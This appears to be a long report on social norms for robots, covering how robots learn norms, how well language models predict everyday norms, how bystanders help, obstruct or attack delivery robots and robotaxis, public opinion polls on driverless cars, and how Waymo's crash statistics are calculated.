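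The answers give the robot a starting table of contexts and actions, with a strength for each norm. People then correct it in what Malle and colleagues call a Norm-Learning Game. For example, a hospital robot starts with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room. A person gives it a task, such as delivering medicine, and it proposes a plan. The person can then point out that the robot has mistaken the context, missed a norm or put two norms in the wrong order. The robot might learn to announce itself when it brings medicine and to answer the patient's questions, although both mean breaking the silence. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, where mistakes harm nobody.

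The method also changes who decides how much efficiency matters. The route planner above converts a person's discomfort into metres of travel, at a rate the firm sets. Malle and colleagues would instead treat "be efficient" as another norm, perhaps a mild one with a strength of 0.3, and ask the community how much it matters compared with being polite. They had not yet tested the whole system when they proposed it.

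### Asking a language model

Language models have learned many social norms from text, which could save researchers from collecting them one situation at a time. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate different behaviors are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations of behavior and situation. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models were each more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

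This comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked the models to predict the average rating but asked people for their own. A person who disagreed with the majority therefore counted as inaccurate. The models also made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of reading in church 2.7 out of 9, while people rated it 6.4, presumably because they were thinking of hymn books. Different models tended to make similar errors, so a robot's makers could not rely on a second model to catch them.

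Predicting a rating is also easier than acting on it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put current models in charge of a simulated household robot. In one set of 100 episodes, the robot served a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean New Year, and had to follow customs it had been told about. The two best models passed 87% of these episodes. To check that the models were following the family's instructions and not just what they already knew about Korea, the study reversed the customs in 11 episodes, for example by having children eat before their elders. Seven models had passed these 11 episodes a total of 57 times under the original customs, and 56 of those passes held under the reversed ones. These results suggest that current models can follow a stated norm even when it contradicts the usual one.

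The models did worst when several people wanted different things. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of the episodes designed to test this. Models were also relatively weak at judging what information to share with whom. In one episode, a man asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, who later asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the secret, hints at it or lies. Real homes are harder than the simulation, which gave each episode one right outcome and left out the difficulties of controlling a body.

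Large models may also be too slow for a robot that has to decide quickly which way to turn. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *E-SocialNav*, trained a small language model for this, and it chose socially suitable movements better than general models without such training. However, one of those general models was GPT-4o, which is now a weak baseline. In the household simulation, it passed 24% of all episodes, while GPT-6 Astra passed 84%.

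### When robots break norms

Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, tested what happens when a robot behaves badly in person. Sixty people each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled, one-armed robot that researchers partly controlled from out of sight. With half the players, Fetch rammed boxes marked "Fragile", kept going into the player's turn, made a loud noise in a laboratory where everyone had to be quiet, and finally stole a cup from the player's bin.

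| Players' ratings | Robot kept the norms | Robot broke them |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (5 to 25) | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Enjoyment (9 to 45) | 37.6 | 35.0 |
| Discomfort (6 to 30) | 11.6 | 14.8 |

The differences in trust and enjoyment were only just significant, while the evidence for discomfort was stronger. Ratings of the robot's warmth and competence did not change significantly. The theft appeared to cost the player two dollars and often let Fetch win by one object, whereas players in the other group usually won. Some of the lost trust and enjoyment may therefore have come from losing the game. The players also said the theft and the lost time bothered them more than the damaged boxes or the noise. Bystanders may also mind a breach less when it harms somebody else.

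People don't always respond to a robot that breaks a social norm as they would to a person who does. Lawrence describes an experiment by Short and colleagues in which people became more engaged with a robot, and credited it with more of a mind, when it cheated at rock-paper-scissors. In another, by Korman and colleagues, people who watched videos of a robot littering or pushing into a queue tended to dismiss its behaviour as unintentional. In *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, however, people trusted a robot more when it followed three rules of politeness than when it followed none.

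### Seven objections to norm-following robots

These experiments test whether people like robots that follow norms, which does not show whether the norms are good. Two philosophers raise seven objections to the assumption that they are good. The philosophers want engineers to continue the work but stop treating a norm as right merely because people follow it.

One objection is that a list of norms reflects the biases of the people who wrote it. The philosophers imagine a western European firm whose receptionist robot asks visitors to uncover their faces. Most visitors would comply without thinking about it, but a Muslim woman who wears a veil might find the request insulting. The firm could consult more people and change the list, and the Seollal experiment suggests that the robot would follow the new one. But someone has to notice the omission first, and that may not happen until a visitor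 is offended.

Critics call it paternalism when designers impose norms on users for the users' own good, such as by making a robot ignore any command that contains a swear word. Distinguishing the norms a robot follows from those it enforces answers much of this objection. A robot that never swears, for example, doesn't restrict anyone else's speech. Designers could make robots follow norms themselves but enforce them on people only when someone is in danger, which would also have spared the veiled visitor.

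Letting users vote on a robot's norms risks a tyranny of the majority. If 51% of users want one norm and 49% another, nearly half have to live with a robot they think behaves badly. Majorities have also supported norms as unjust as racial segregation. Language models could add to the problem, because a model can predict the average view well and still miss reasonable disagreement. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a test built on 210 domestic scenarios, gives the example of someone who is upset but concentrating on work. Some people would want the robot to comfort them, and others would want it to stay quietly nearby. A robot at home can learn what each person prefers, but a robot on a pavement serves everyone at once, so some protections, such as keeping ramps clear, should hold however the majority votes.

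A vote can also go wrong because people misjudge each other's views, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. Prentice and Miller found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they thought their friends approved of it. A robot that learned from these students' behaviour would pick up a norm that many of them privately disliked, and would then make it look even more popular. The philosophers suggest discussing norms with users in focus groups, but people may hide their views there if they wrongly think the others disagree. Anonymous questionnaires seem safer, particularly if they ask people both what they think and what they believe others think, because a large gap between the two answers would reveal the mistake.

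Even when people know that a norm is bad, they may follow it because doing so is easier. Staff who believe in equality between men and women might still choose a male voice for a robot that gives orders and a female one for a robot that helps. But programming a robot, unlike following a habit, requires someone to make the choice explicitly, and colleagues can then question it.

Norms also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. In early 2020, the spread of Covid-19 would have turned a robot's handshake from a polite greeting into a dangerous one. A firm can remove a norm from its whole fleet with one software update, but knowing when to do so is harder. The first office workers to stop wearing suits seemed to be breaking a norm, and it became clear only later that they had been changing it. A robot will be rude if it drops a norm too soon, but it may help prolong a fading norm if it waits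 too long.

The last objection is that robots change the norms they are supposed to follow. A robot with a nurse's bedside manner cannot give painkillers, so patients have to learn when to ask it for help and when to call a person. People may also come to accept a machine's company as good enough for the sick. Shirado and colleagues' driving experiment offers some evidence of such changes, since drivers whose cars swerved automatically never learned to take turns. However, robots that ignore norms can change them too, so the objection is a reason for caution about introducing any robot, not just those that follow norms, and not every change is for the worse. Hospitals could try robots with a bedside manner on a few wards and ask patients and nurses what had changed before buying more.

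### Culture and disability

Unlike a household robot, which can learn one family's customs, a robot in a park meets everybody. Fiedler, in *What's appropriate?!*, finds fault with two ways of dealing with this. If the robot treats everyone alike, for example by always speaking German and using formal titles, it suits the group whose norms its designers chose and excludes others. If it adapts to each person, it may act on stereotypes. A robot that spoke German to elderly women but assumed that a person of colour spoke English could be racist, even if its designers meant well.

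Some route planners already adapt in this way. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes a model that varies the space a robot leaves around people according to their gender. A robot in the street would presumably have to guess their gender from their appearance.

Disabled people may need a robot to behave differently around them, which makes treating everyone alike harder to defend. A robot could detect wheelchairs and give them more room, but it would miss some, and it could not detect many other disabilities. Rules about places avoid part of this problem. A robot that never waits on a ramp would have been out of Ackerman's way without having to detect her wheelchair. The accessibility council that Chaney asked for could help firms find such rules before a collision happens.

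Other needs are harder to meet with rules about places. A blind pedestrian can't see that a robot has moved aside to leave her 1.2 m of space, and may want to hear where it is. Yet Fiedler reports that rules for robots in traffic allow sound signals only as warnings, so a robot generally needs a special permit to say "hello".

### Human norms or robot norms

*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* records a discussion session in which researchers debated whether robots should follow human norms or have their own. The main advantage of copying human norms is that people already know them. A norm invented for robots would also begin without people's agreement, which seems to affect how much trust a machine earns by following a norm. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports five studies using economic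 games and finds that, in groups that included bots, making agreement on a norm clearer could increase trust in those who followed it.

But human norms suit human bodies and abilities. Friends can walk close behind one another, whereas *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots* found that people felt more comfortable with a robot, and trusted it more, when it followed them at Hall's social distance instead of his closer personal distance. Fiedler also objects on moral grounds to copying human norms. She argues that if many accepted norms are oppressive, robots should embody norms that are just instead of existing ones. She admits that there can be no final answer about which norms are just, and a firm that decided alone would again be open to the charge of paternalism.

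Copying human norms seems better where people have to coordinate with a robot at a glance, such as when they pass it in a corridor or queue behind it. Separate norms make more sense where a human norm depends on abilities the robot lacks. For example, a person may pause at the top of a ramp without offending anyone because she will notice a wheelchair user coming and step aside, but a robot that might not notice should keep off the ramp.

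## How bystanders help, obstruct and attack robots

Firms choose the norms a robot follows before deploying it, but the people it meets have their own ideas about how to treat it. They push robots out of snowdrifts, stand in their way and occasionally smash them. These acts can set or enforce a norm, such as that people should help a stranded robot or that robots don't belong on the pavement. But people also block robots for fun and try to steal them. As a rough test, someone who obstructs or damages a robot is enforcing a norm if they think the robot, or the firm behind it, has broken a rule, and they would stop if the violation ended.

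### Robots stuck in the snow

In December 2021, Dobrosovestnova watched Starship's delivery robots in Tallinn for an hour or two on each of four days. She saw people help them five times. Three times, passers-by helped a robot stuck in snow by clearing the snow with a foot or gently pushing the robot. One person lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's path, and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing. Help seems to have been fairly common, though heavy snow covered the streets on two of the four days. She gave up on counting people's reactions to the robots because a single observer would miss too many.

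People were not yet sure whether they should help. In 194 social media posts from that autumn and early winter, some people described rescues, while others argued that developers needed to see the robots fail in order to fix them. One poster wondered whether the robots were like young animals, best left alone until "the mummy robot" arrived. The following August, Dobrosovestnova watched a cyclist stop near a robot that was hanging off the edge of a pavement. He put a foot down, hesitated and was about to get off his bicycle when the robot freed itself.

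Her later interviews suggest that a norm was forming. She spoke to 15 passers-by (12 in Tallinn and three in Cambridge, England) and to six people from Tallinn shops and cafés that used the robots. Most said they had helped a robot or would. One woman thought it might be "disrespectful or impolite" to walk past a stuck robot, and wanted to set her children an example. Another believed that helping had become more common after the media reported it, because at first nobody knew whether a robot standing in the snow was supposed to be there. The reports may have led people to expect that others help and that others approve of helping, the two expectations that a social norm needs in Bicchieri's account.

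However, all the interviewees broadly favoured the robots, and many came from fashionable districts or worked in research and design. Their answers therefore can't show how widely other people shared the norm.

Stopping for the robots did not always help them. Estonian law required drivers to give way to them at crossings, but the robots would not cross while they detected headlights, so the driver and the robot each waited for the other to go.

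### Whether seeing help makes people helpful

In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn to help robots by watching others do it. They showed 210 Americans videos of a simulated city in 2050, where pedestrians and delivery robots shared the streets. They randomly assigned each participant to see people helping robots, robots helping people, or people helping each other. The helper warned of an approaching car, passed on news of a closed road or picked up misplaced rubbish.

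Participants then imagined themselves in similar situations and rated their own duty to help on a scale from −10 (prohibited) to 10 (required), where 0 meant allowed and 5 meant encouraged.

| What participants had watched | Duty to help a robot | Duty to help a person |
|---|---|---|
| Robots helping people | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| People helping robots | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| People helping people | 1.58 | 4.49 |

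Participants who had seen people help robots felt only slightly more duty towards robots than those who had not seen robots give or receive help, and the difference was small compared with the spread of individual answers. Participants who had seen robots help people felt almost as much duty towards a robot as towards a person.

The videos of people helping robots raised participants' rating of how far a pedestrian ought to help a robot from 3.19 to 4.72, but participants did not feel equally obliged to help robots themselves. Chi and colleagues suggest that reciprocity explains the difference, since people feel they owe something to robots that help people.

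This finding need not contradict the woman in Tallinn who credited media reports. People there had been unsure whether a stationary robot needed anything, and they could learn this from the reports. The participants in the experiment could see what the robot needed, so they learned less from watching someone help. They also only rated videos of an imaginary future and did not have to stop and help a robot themselves.

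Bystanders may help robots less often as robots become more familiar. Participants who knew more about delivery robots tended to see them as more socially intelligent, and so felt less obliged to help them.

### Unpaid work for the robot's owner

A person who frees a stuck delivery robot saves its owner the cost of sending someone. Some of the posts from Estonia objected to this as "crowd-sourced free labor", and one advised letting stuck robots rust. Dobrosovestnova takes the objection seriously, arguing that help has economic value even if nobody pays for it, and that a firm that designs a robot to look needy is manipulating people into helping.

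She replies that help can also be a form of care, often for other people. Her interviewees thought of the customer waiting for a meal or the children watching them. She does not try to settle which description is right, and in most cases both are. Someone who holds a door for a human courier also saves a delivery firm a few seconds, but hardly anyone would call that exploitation.

The objection is stronger when people can't easily refuse. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul and interviewed staff at 15 businesses. Shop workers had to carry orders outside, load the robots and split large orders between several of them. If they were slow to open the lid, an app beeped repeatedly and then someone telephoned. Field operators in ordinary clothes followed the robots and hid in nearby buildings while customers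 collected their food, coming out only if a customer struggled. The operators were employed to help the robots, whereas the shop workers had taken on tasks that a delivery rider used to do.

Pedestrians in Seoul also did most of the work of avoiding collisions, which Cheon and Shin call "robot privilege". The robots honked at people in their way, or announced that they were making a delivery and asked to pass, but they went silently round dogs, boxes and other robots. One honked repeatedly at a man handing out leaflets who was looking at his phone. It could presumably have gone round him as it would a dog, so the firm's design, more than any agreement among pedestrians, set the rule about who gives way. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly seen people do such "accommodation work" for robots portrayed as fully autonomous.

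Firms could be more open about when their robots need help. Remote operators often get robots out of trouble, which hides the robots' difficulties from the public. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) explores robots that show passers-by when they are uncertain. Its field study found that people can feel affection for a working robot's mistakes, but it also warns that strangers may give unreliable help. Showing uncertainty lets people decide whether to help, which is fairer than giving robots a pleading voice.

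### Children and a robot in a shopping centre

The best-studied abuse of robots is by children, and it has little to do with enforcing norms. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić et al., 2015) describes a humanoid robot on wheels in a Japanese shopping centre. Children persistently blocked its way, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it.

The researchers built a statistical model that predicted when abuse was likely from factors such as how long children had been with the robot and whether adults were near. They combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could anticipate abuse and leave in time. It headed for places with more people or taller people, who were likely to be adults and might tell the children off. Abuse became less frequent when they tried this in the shopping centre, although the robot's new behaviour did not teach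 the children anything.

For *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Nomura and colleagues then interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Most had been curious about how it would react, or had enjoyed the abuse, while thinking of the robot as humanlike. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. None of this suggests that the children thought the robot had broken a rule.

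These answers suggest that humanlike design may not protect robots as well as many people hope. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), which studies how people respond to robot abuse, cites earlier research in which people felt more empathy for robots with more humanlike features. But a humanlike robot may also react in more interesting ways, which is what many of the children wanted. A design that makes onlookers more protective could therefore also make bored children more interested in provoking the robot.

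Adults play with robots too, usually more gently. Dobrosovestnova saw no bullying in Tallinn, but people stood in front of robots or nudged them to see what would happen. A photographer pushed one slightly off its path while taking pictures. A delivery rider in Seoul complained that "everyone touches it at least once". A single poke is harmless, but hundreds of them may keep a robot behind schedule all day.

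### Blocking robots as a protest

Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor arrested in Philadelphia, blocked delivery robots because she objected to companies that "displace human delivery workers in order to enrich their own bottom line", according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). The robots had arrived in March, and she stood in front of them whenever she had time. She usually delayed them for a few minutes, but on 14 October she stayed longer and the police came (Sottile, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, 2026).

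She objected to the robot being there at all because it was doing a courier's job, so she would have objected even if it had been polite and kept a perfect distance. Her protest differs from that of a driver who honks to punish a particular manoeuvre.

In July 2023 a group of San Francisco street-safety activists called Safe Street Rebel publicised a way to stop the driverless cars of Waymo and its then rival Cruise. They exploited the cars' caution by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet, which kept a car from moving until someone removed the cone. The activists were also protesting to the state regulator, which was about to decide whether both firms could expand their paid services. They complained that the cars obstructed buses and emergency vehicles and monitored the public with their cameras. Waymo called the tactic vandalism. The regulator approved the expansion in August.

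The activists' videos show that the method worked, but not how many cars were stopped or how many people took part. Some people who copied the activists may simply have enjoyed disabling a car with a cone.

### "Clanker" and kinder words

Insulting robots is an easier way to express disapproval than obstructing or attacking them. The slur "clanker" comes from *Star Wars*, where soldiers use it for enemy robots. In the summer of 2025 it spread online as an insult for delivery robots, chatbots and AI in general. US Senator Ruben Gallego used it to promote a bill that would let customer service callers speak to a human.

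Calling a robot a "clanker" can act as an informal sanction on people who hear it, even though the robot can't feel shame. A customer may be embarrassed to collect dinner from one, and a passer-by may conclude that other people disapprove of the robots. That conclusion could be wrong, because much of the word's popularity comes from jokes, and people who repeat them can make hostility look more common than it is, much as students who drank to fit in made heavy drinking look popular. Some comic videos also recast racist scenes with robots as the victims, and critics object that these let people enjoy racist tropes under the pretext of joking about machines.

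Words can also express approval. In Seoul, passers-by called the robots "cute", while people who worked alongside them used *giteukhada*, a Korean word for something like admirable effort. One man used it after seeing a robot get itself off a kerb. Staff at a business in Tallinn called every robot that came "Rops", short for the Estonian word for robot. It is unclear whether any of these words changes behaviour, and the evidence on "clanker" is so far anecdotal. Researchers could test this by letting people overhear either the slur or a friendly nickname, then counting how many stop to help a stuck robot.

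### Damage, theft and fire

HitchBOT, the target of one of the best-known attacks on a robot, could talk but not walk or drive, so it hardly counts as an autonomous machine. Its Canadian makers left it by the road to see whether people would take it to its destination. Strangers carried it across Canada in 2014 and later around Germany. In July 2015 it began a trip from Massachusetts to San Francisco, but about two weeks later somebody destroyed it in Philadelphia. Nobody established who did it, so any account of the motive is a guess.

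Reports of attacks on robots can be frequent even if nearly everyone leaves the robots alone, because each robot meets many people and a single vandal can destroy it. Suppose a delivery robot meets 500 people a day and one encounter in 10,000 ends in an attack. The robot will suffer an attack every 20 days on average, and a fleet of 50 will suffer two or three a day.

Counts of attacks on robots are scarce. The *New York Times* reported in December 2018 that people had attacked Waymo's test vans in Chandler, Arizona, at least 21 times in two years. They threw rocks and slashed tyres, and one man pointed a gun at the person supervising a van. A family who had confronted the vans said that one had nearly hit their son, so their confrontations seem like an attempt to enforce a norm.

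The evidence on delivery robots from 2025 and 2026 is mostly news reports and videos. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes people kicking, beating and defacing robots in cities across the United States. Such reports show that the problem is widespread but give no rate per robot or per delivery. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) observes that academic research also leaves many difficulties in public trials undocumented, because journals give researchers little reason to write up what went wrong.

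Theft is easier to explain than other attacks on robots. 404 Media reported in 2023 that two people had tried to steal a Serve robot, that the company gave the robot's video to Los Angeles police, and that the case led to convictions. The thieves presumably wanted the robot or its contents and weren't objecting to how it behaved.

The fires are harder to interpret. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo, smashed its windows and covered it in graffiti. Someone then threw a firework inside, and the car burned out. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people set fire to at least five Waymos. The company said the cars had simply been nearby and that it did not believe anyone had targeted them deliberately. At least six cars burned in the two incidents, which is very few compared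 with the hundreds of thousands of trips Waymo now runs each week, but that count excludes lesser damage such as slashed tyres and broken sensors.

### Why people attack robots

A low risk of punishment may explain why people do not hold back from attacking robots, but it does not explain why they want to attack them. A robot can't hit back, and often no owner is in sight. In the shopping-centre study, the robot suffered less abuse when it moved closer to adults, which fits this explanation fairly well. But the vans in Chandler usually had a person inside, and people attacked them anyway. Delivery robots also carry cameras, as the would-be thieves in Los Angeles discovered, so attacking one may be riskier than kicking over a parked bicycle. And Marvin has said she will block robots again despite her arrest.

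Resentment over jobs is one possible motive for hostility toward robots, and Marvin states it plainly. But delivery riders in Seoul were not the most hostile, as one might expect if this were the main cause. They told Cheon and Shin that they did not see the robots as competitors, because the robots were slow, stopped unpredictably and could not work in the rain. The riders may change their minds if the robots improve, and Seoul's official test districts are not typical of cities elsewhere. Marvin's case also shows that people can act on behalf of workers whose jobs they have never done.

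People who resent surveillance have grounds for complaint too. Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026) reports two Chicago lawsuits accusing Coco and Serve of collecting measurements of customers' faces and hands. The plaintiffs sued, so resentment need not lead to violence. To show that it sometimes does, researchers would need to know what attackers were thinking, or at least whether they targeted the cameras.

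Some of the resentment may have little to do with robots. One man whom Dobrosovestnova interviewed had wanted to drive over a Starship robot when he saw it crossing the road. On reflection, he decided he was really angry with a private company for cluttering a public space, and that electric scooters were much the same. If people damage robots about as often as they damage rental scooters parked on the same streets, the damage may not need an explanation specific to robots.

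Crowd behaviour is the most plausible explanation for the fires. In a crowd, each person is less likely to be caught, and cheering can make destruction seem acceptable for a few minutes. This also explains why the Chinatown attack had no clear demand and why the Los Angeles cars burned during a protest about immigration. But it does not explain why crowds choose driverless cars. It may be enough that an empty robotaxi will not drive at people to escape and that burning it hurts nobody inside. Some people in those crowds may also have hated the cars. Video of the fires can't show which of these reasons applied.

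Firms probably hold much of the evidence that could help explain why people attack robots, because their robots record where they were, who was near and what happened. If impunity matters most, attacks per hour should rise in quiet streets at night. If crowds encourage attacks, they should be concentrated at festivals, protests and big matches. If people resent robots for taking jobs, attacks should increase after a fleet replaces local couriers. Even good records would not show why a particular person kicked a particular robot, so researchers would still have to ask people, as Nomura and colleagues did with the children.

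## What publics accept, and how experience and institutions change it

Only a small minority of people rescue robots or set fire to them. Polls cover the wider public, and in Britain most people say they do not want driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about the cars, making them the most wary of the eight publics. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that their biggest fear was job losses.

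In January, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether driverless cars should be allowed at all, and an undated YouGov poll asked how much they trusted driverless taxis. London's city government, the GLA (2026), commissioned a June poll of Londoners. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers the United States. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports results from 29 countries in the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration between research institutes.

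| Source | People asked | Question about driverless cars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 5,168 British adults | Should they be allowed on British roads? | 20% yes, 62% no |
| YouGov | The same 5,168 adults | Would you be willing to ride in one? | 23% willing, 68% unwilling |
| YouGov | 1,000 British adults | How much do you trust driverless taxis? | 17% a great deal or a fair amount, 79% not much or not at all |
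| GLA | 1,053 London adults | Do you support their use as taxis in London? | 29% support, 42% oppose |
| YouGov | 1,112 American adults | How enthusiastic are you about their development? | 32% very or somewhat, 61% not very or not at all |
| Bautista and colleagues | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries | How comfortable would you be riding in one? | 57% uncomfortable |

The answers depend partly on the question. Londoners look much less hostile than Britons as a whole, but the London poll asked whether people supported the cars rather than whether the cars should be legal, and 29% of Londoners neither supported nor opposed them. In the 29-country survey, "uncomfortable" means a score of 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, so a person who answered 4 does not count as uncomfortable. That survey ran from late 2022 to early 2026, and many people answered before most of today's robotaxi services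 opened.

People accept robots more readily for some tasks, such as giving directions, than for others. Dubai Future Foundation's *Social Robots and Society* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 Dubai residents, in which 74.5% supported robots in shopping malls, 69.6% in airports and 59.6% in hotels. The World Economic Forum's *How can we design social robots* adds that respondents were more cautious about robots in hospitals, dental clinics and schools, and preferred to leave complaints and entertainment to people. The laboratory that ran the survey also puts robots in the city's malls, so it had an interest in positive results.

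According to Prolific North's *Keep robots out of schools and hospitals* (2026), a study by Hexagon, which sells robotics, found that people want robots in warehouses and factories but not in hospitals or schools. Hexagon also has an interest in this result, because its customers are mostly industrial. But the Dubai survey found similar caution about hospitals and schools, which makes the result easier to believe.

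Dubai's residents preferred robots that were roughly human in shape but plainly mechanical to very humanlike or animal-like ones, though Emiratis were more accepting of humanlike designs than expatriates were. On 4 December, YouGov asked the British public whether companies should be allowed to make robots that look exactly like humans (*Do you think that companies that make robots should or should not*, 2026). Someone who finds such robots creepy could still answer yes, because the question is about what companies should be allowed to make.

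### Why answers differ by task, country and age

A car's mistake can kill its passenger, whereas a robot that gives wrong directions in a mall delays a shopper by a few minutes. But danger can't be the whole explanation, because in the 29-country survey only about half of people were uncomfortable with the idea of a robot operating on them, fewer than were uncomfortable in a driverless car. Perhaps they imagine a surgeon standing by. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* (November 2026) found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, perhaps for a similar reason. It may also help that trains run on tracks and that London has had a driverless railway, the Docklands Light Railway, since 1987.

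Country seems to matter little at first sight. Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and differences between people in the same country for the rest. The usual formula for a model like theirs gives each person a hidden level of discomfort, which varies within a country with a variance of 3.29. If v is the variance between countries and countries account for 6% of the total, then

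v / (v + 3.29) = 0.06, so v = 0.21 (approximately)

The standard deviation between countries is the square root of v, about 0.46 in log odds. If 57% of people in an average country are uncomfortable with driverless cars, about 68% would be in a country one standard deviation above the average, and about 46% in a country one below. So a person's nationality is a poor guide to what they think, but countries can still differ in whether most people are uncomfortable with driverless cars.

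National attitudes to AI in general do not reliably predict attitudes to driverless cars. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than those in other countries with both driverless cars and robotic surgery. Yet in *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement with statements about AI, including those about trust and excitement. Some of this may be a reluctance to agree with survey statements of any sort, since Japan's rates are low throughout the survey.

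Acceptance also varies with age. Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, reports a poll of more than 1,000 drivers in which 54% would not use a fully self-driving car. Among those over 65, 46% would "definitely not" ride in one. Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, also notes that support for robots varies by age. Older drivers have had decades to become confident in their own driving, and fewer of them have probably tried a self-driving car. A single poll can't show whether people grow warier as they age or whether this generation was always warier. Opposition should fade as younger people replace this generation, unless the wariness comes with ageing. In that case it will not fade by itself, although people who have to give up driving may decide they want the cars after all.

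### What people say and what they use

Japan's care robots show that favourable attitudes can be a poor predictor of use. Dubai Future Foundation cites a December 2019 survey in which Japanese people of all ages broadly accepted communication robots. In the same year, a national survey of more than 9,000 eldercare institutions found that 10% had introduced any care robot, and in a 2021 study 2% of people caring for someone at home had used one. Staff often left the robots in storage because the machines could not do enough, did not fit the daily routine or came with too little training.

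Unfavourable attitudes can be just as misleading. In the YouGov poll on taxis, 85% of Britons would choose a human driver if price and convenience were the same, but in practice they rarely are. One of the 18 Chinese robotaxi users whom Deng and He interviewed compared a taxi fare of about 30 yuan with seven or eight for a robotaxi. Low prices, friends' recommendations and curiosity were the main reasons people gave for their first ride. (The discounts may not last. On some later trips Deng and He themselves paid nearly twice the fare of an ordinary ride-hailing car.)

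A robotaxi firm can find enough customers without majority support. London has roughly seven million adults, so the 29% who say they would probably use the service amount to about two million potential customers. The 42% who oppose it would still have to share the streets with robotaxis. Polls like these may therefore be a better guide to the politics of robotaxis than to passenger numbers.

### Does familiarity change minds?

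Deng and He's interviewees generally became more relaxed as they rode more. A man who had taken more than 100 trips used to worry that the car would run out of power or lose its signal, but stopped worrying when neither happened. Experience also made people's trust more selective. One user had sat in a robotaxi for, by his estimate, ten or twenty minutes while it and another robotaxi each waited for the other to move. He kept using the service, but would not choose it in heavy traffic or around many pedestrians. This is an increase in what the earlier discussion of individual trust called specificity, and it is probably more valuable than a general rise in trust.

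Comparing riders with non-riders exaggerates how much riding increases trust, because people who already trust robotaxis are more likely to ride in them. Suppose 20% of a city's residents trust robotaxis before the service opens, and all of them use it but nobody else does. A survey a year later would find that every rider trusts robotaxis and no non-rider does, even if nobody has changed their mind. The same problem affects a large European survey cited by Dubai Future Foundation, in which people with previous experience of robots had more positive attitudes to them. Exposure might reduce fear of the unknown, as the foundation suggests, but people who like robots also seek them out.

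Self-selection is less of a problem with bystanders, who don't choose whether a self-driving car turns into their street. In Pittsburgh, where firms were testing self-driving cars with a safety driver on board, Penmetsa and colleagues (2019) found that cyclists and pedestrians who had encountered one expected greater safety benefits from the technology than those who had not. Enthusiasts may still have been better at recognising the cars and more eager to answer the survey.

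Following one city over time avoids some of these difficulties. In polls by GrowSF, a San Francisco political group, local voters' support for driverless taxis rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. But the cars also drove better by 2025, and Waymo's rival Cruise had left the streets, so familiarity can't explain the whole rise. Support was far lower in London, at 29%, where people could not yet hail a driverless taxi, but San Francisco also has many people who work in technology. It would be fairer to poll London and a similar city without robotaxis before and after the service opens in London, and compare the changes. The GLA's June poll could provide the "before" figure for London.

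### Waymo's safety record and how it is calculated

Public opinion of Waymo does not follow its crash statistics, which are favorable. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The reduction for serious crashes was larger, at 95%, because the 82% figure also includes minor crashes, such as another driver bumping the robotaxi from behind.

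The crash rate for human drivers is an estimate, because nobody can rerun the same trips with people driving. Waymo divides the number of crashes in police records for the areas where it operates by the distance people drive there. It then adjusts the result towards the streets its cars use most, since robotaxis spend more of their time in busy districts, where crashes are more frequent. Both the human and Waymo rates count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

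About 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, according to a federal estimate, whereas Waymo has to report its own. The company therefore divides the human figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. This adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on the estimate. Without the adjustment, Waymo's 18 crashes would compare with 68 instead of 100, and the reduction would be 74%.

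The average human driver is also a low standard in some respects, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes. A careful person who crashes half as often as average would have had 50 crashes instead of 100, and Waymo's 18 would still be 64% fewer. Deaths are harder to compare. At the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, even 270 million miles would produce only about three deaths, too few for a firm conclusion.

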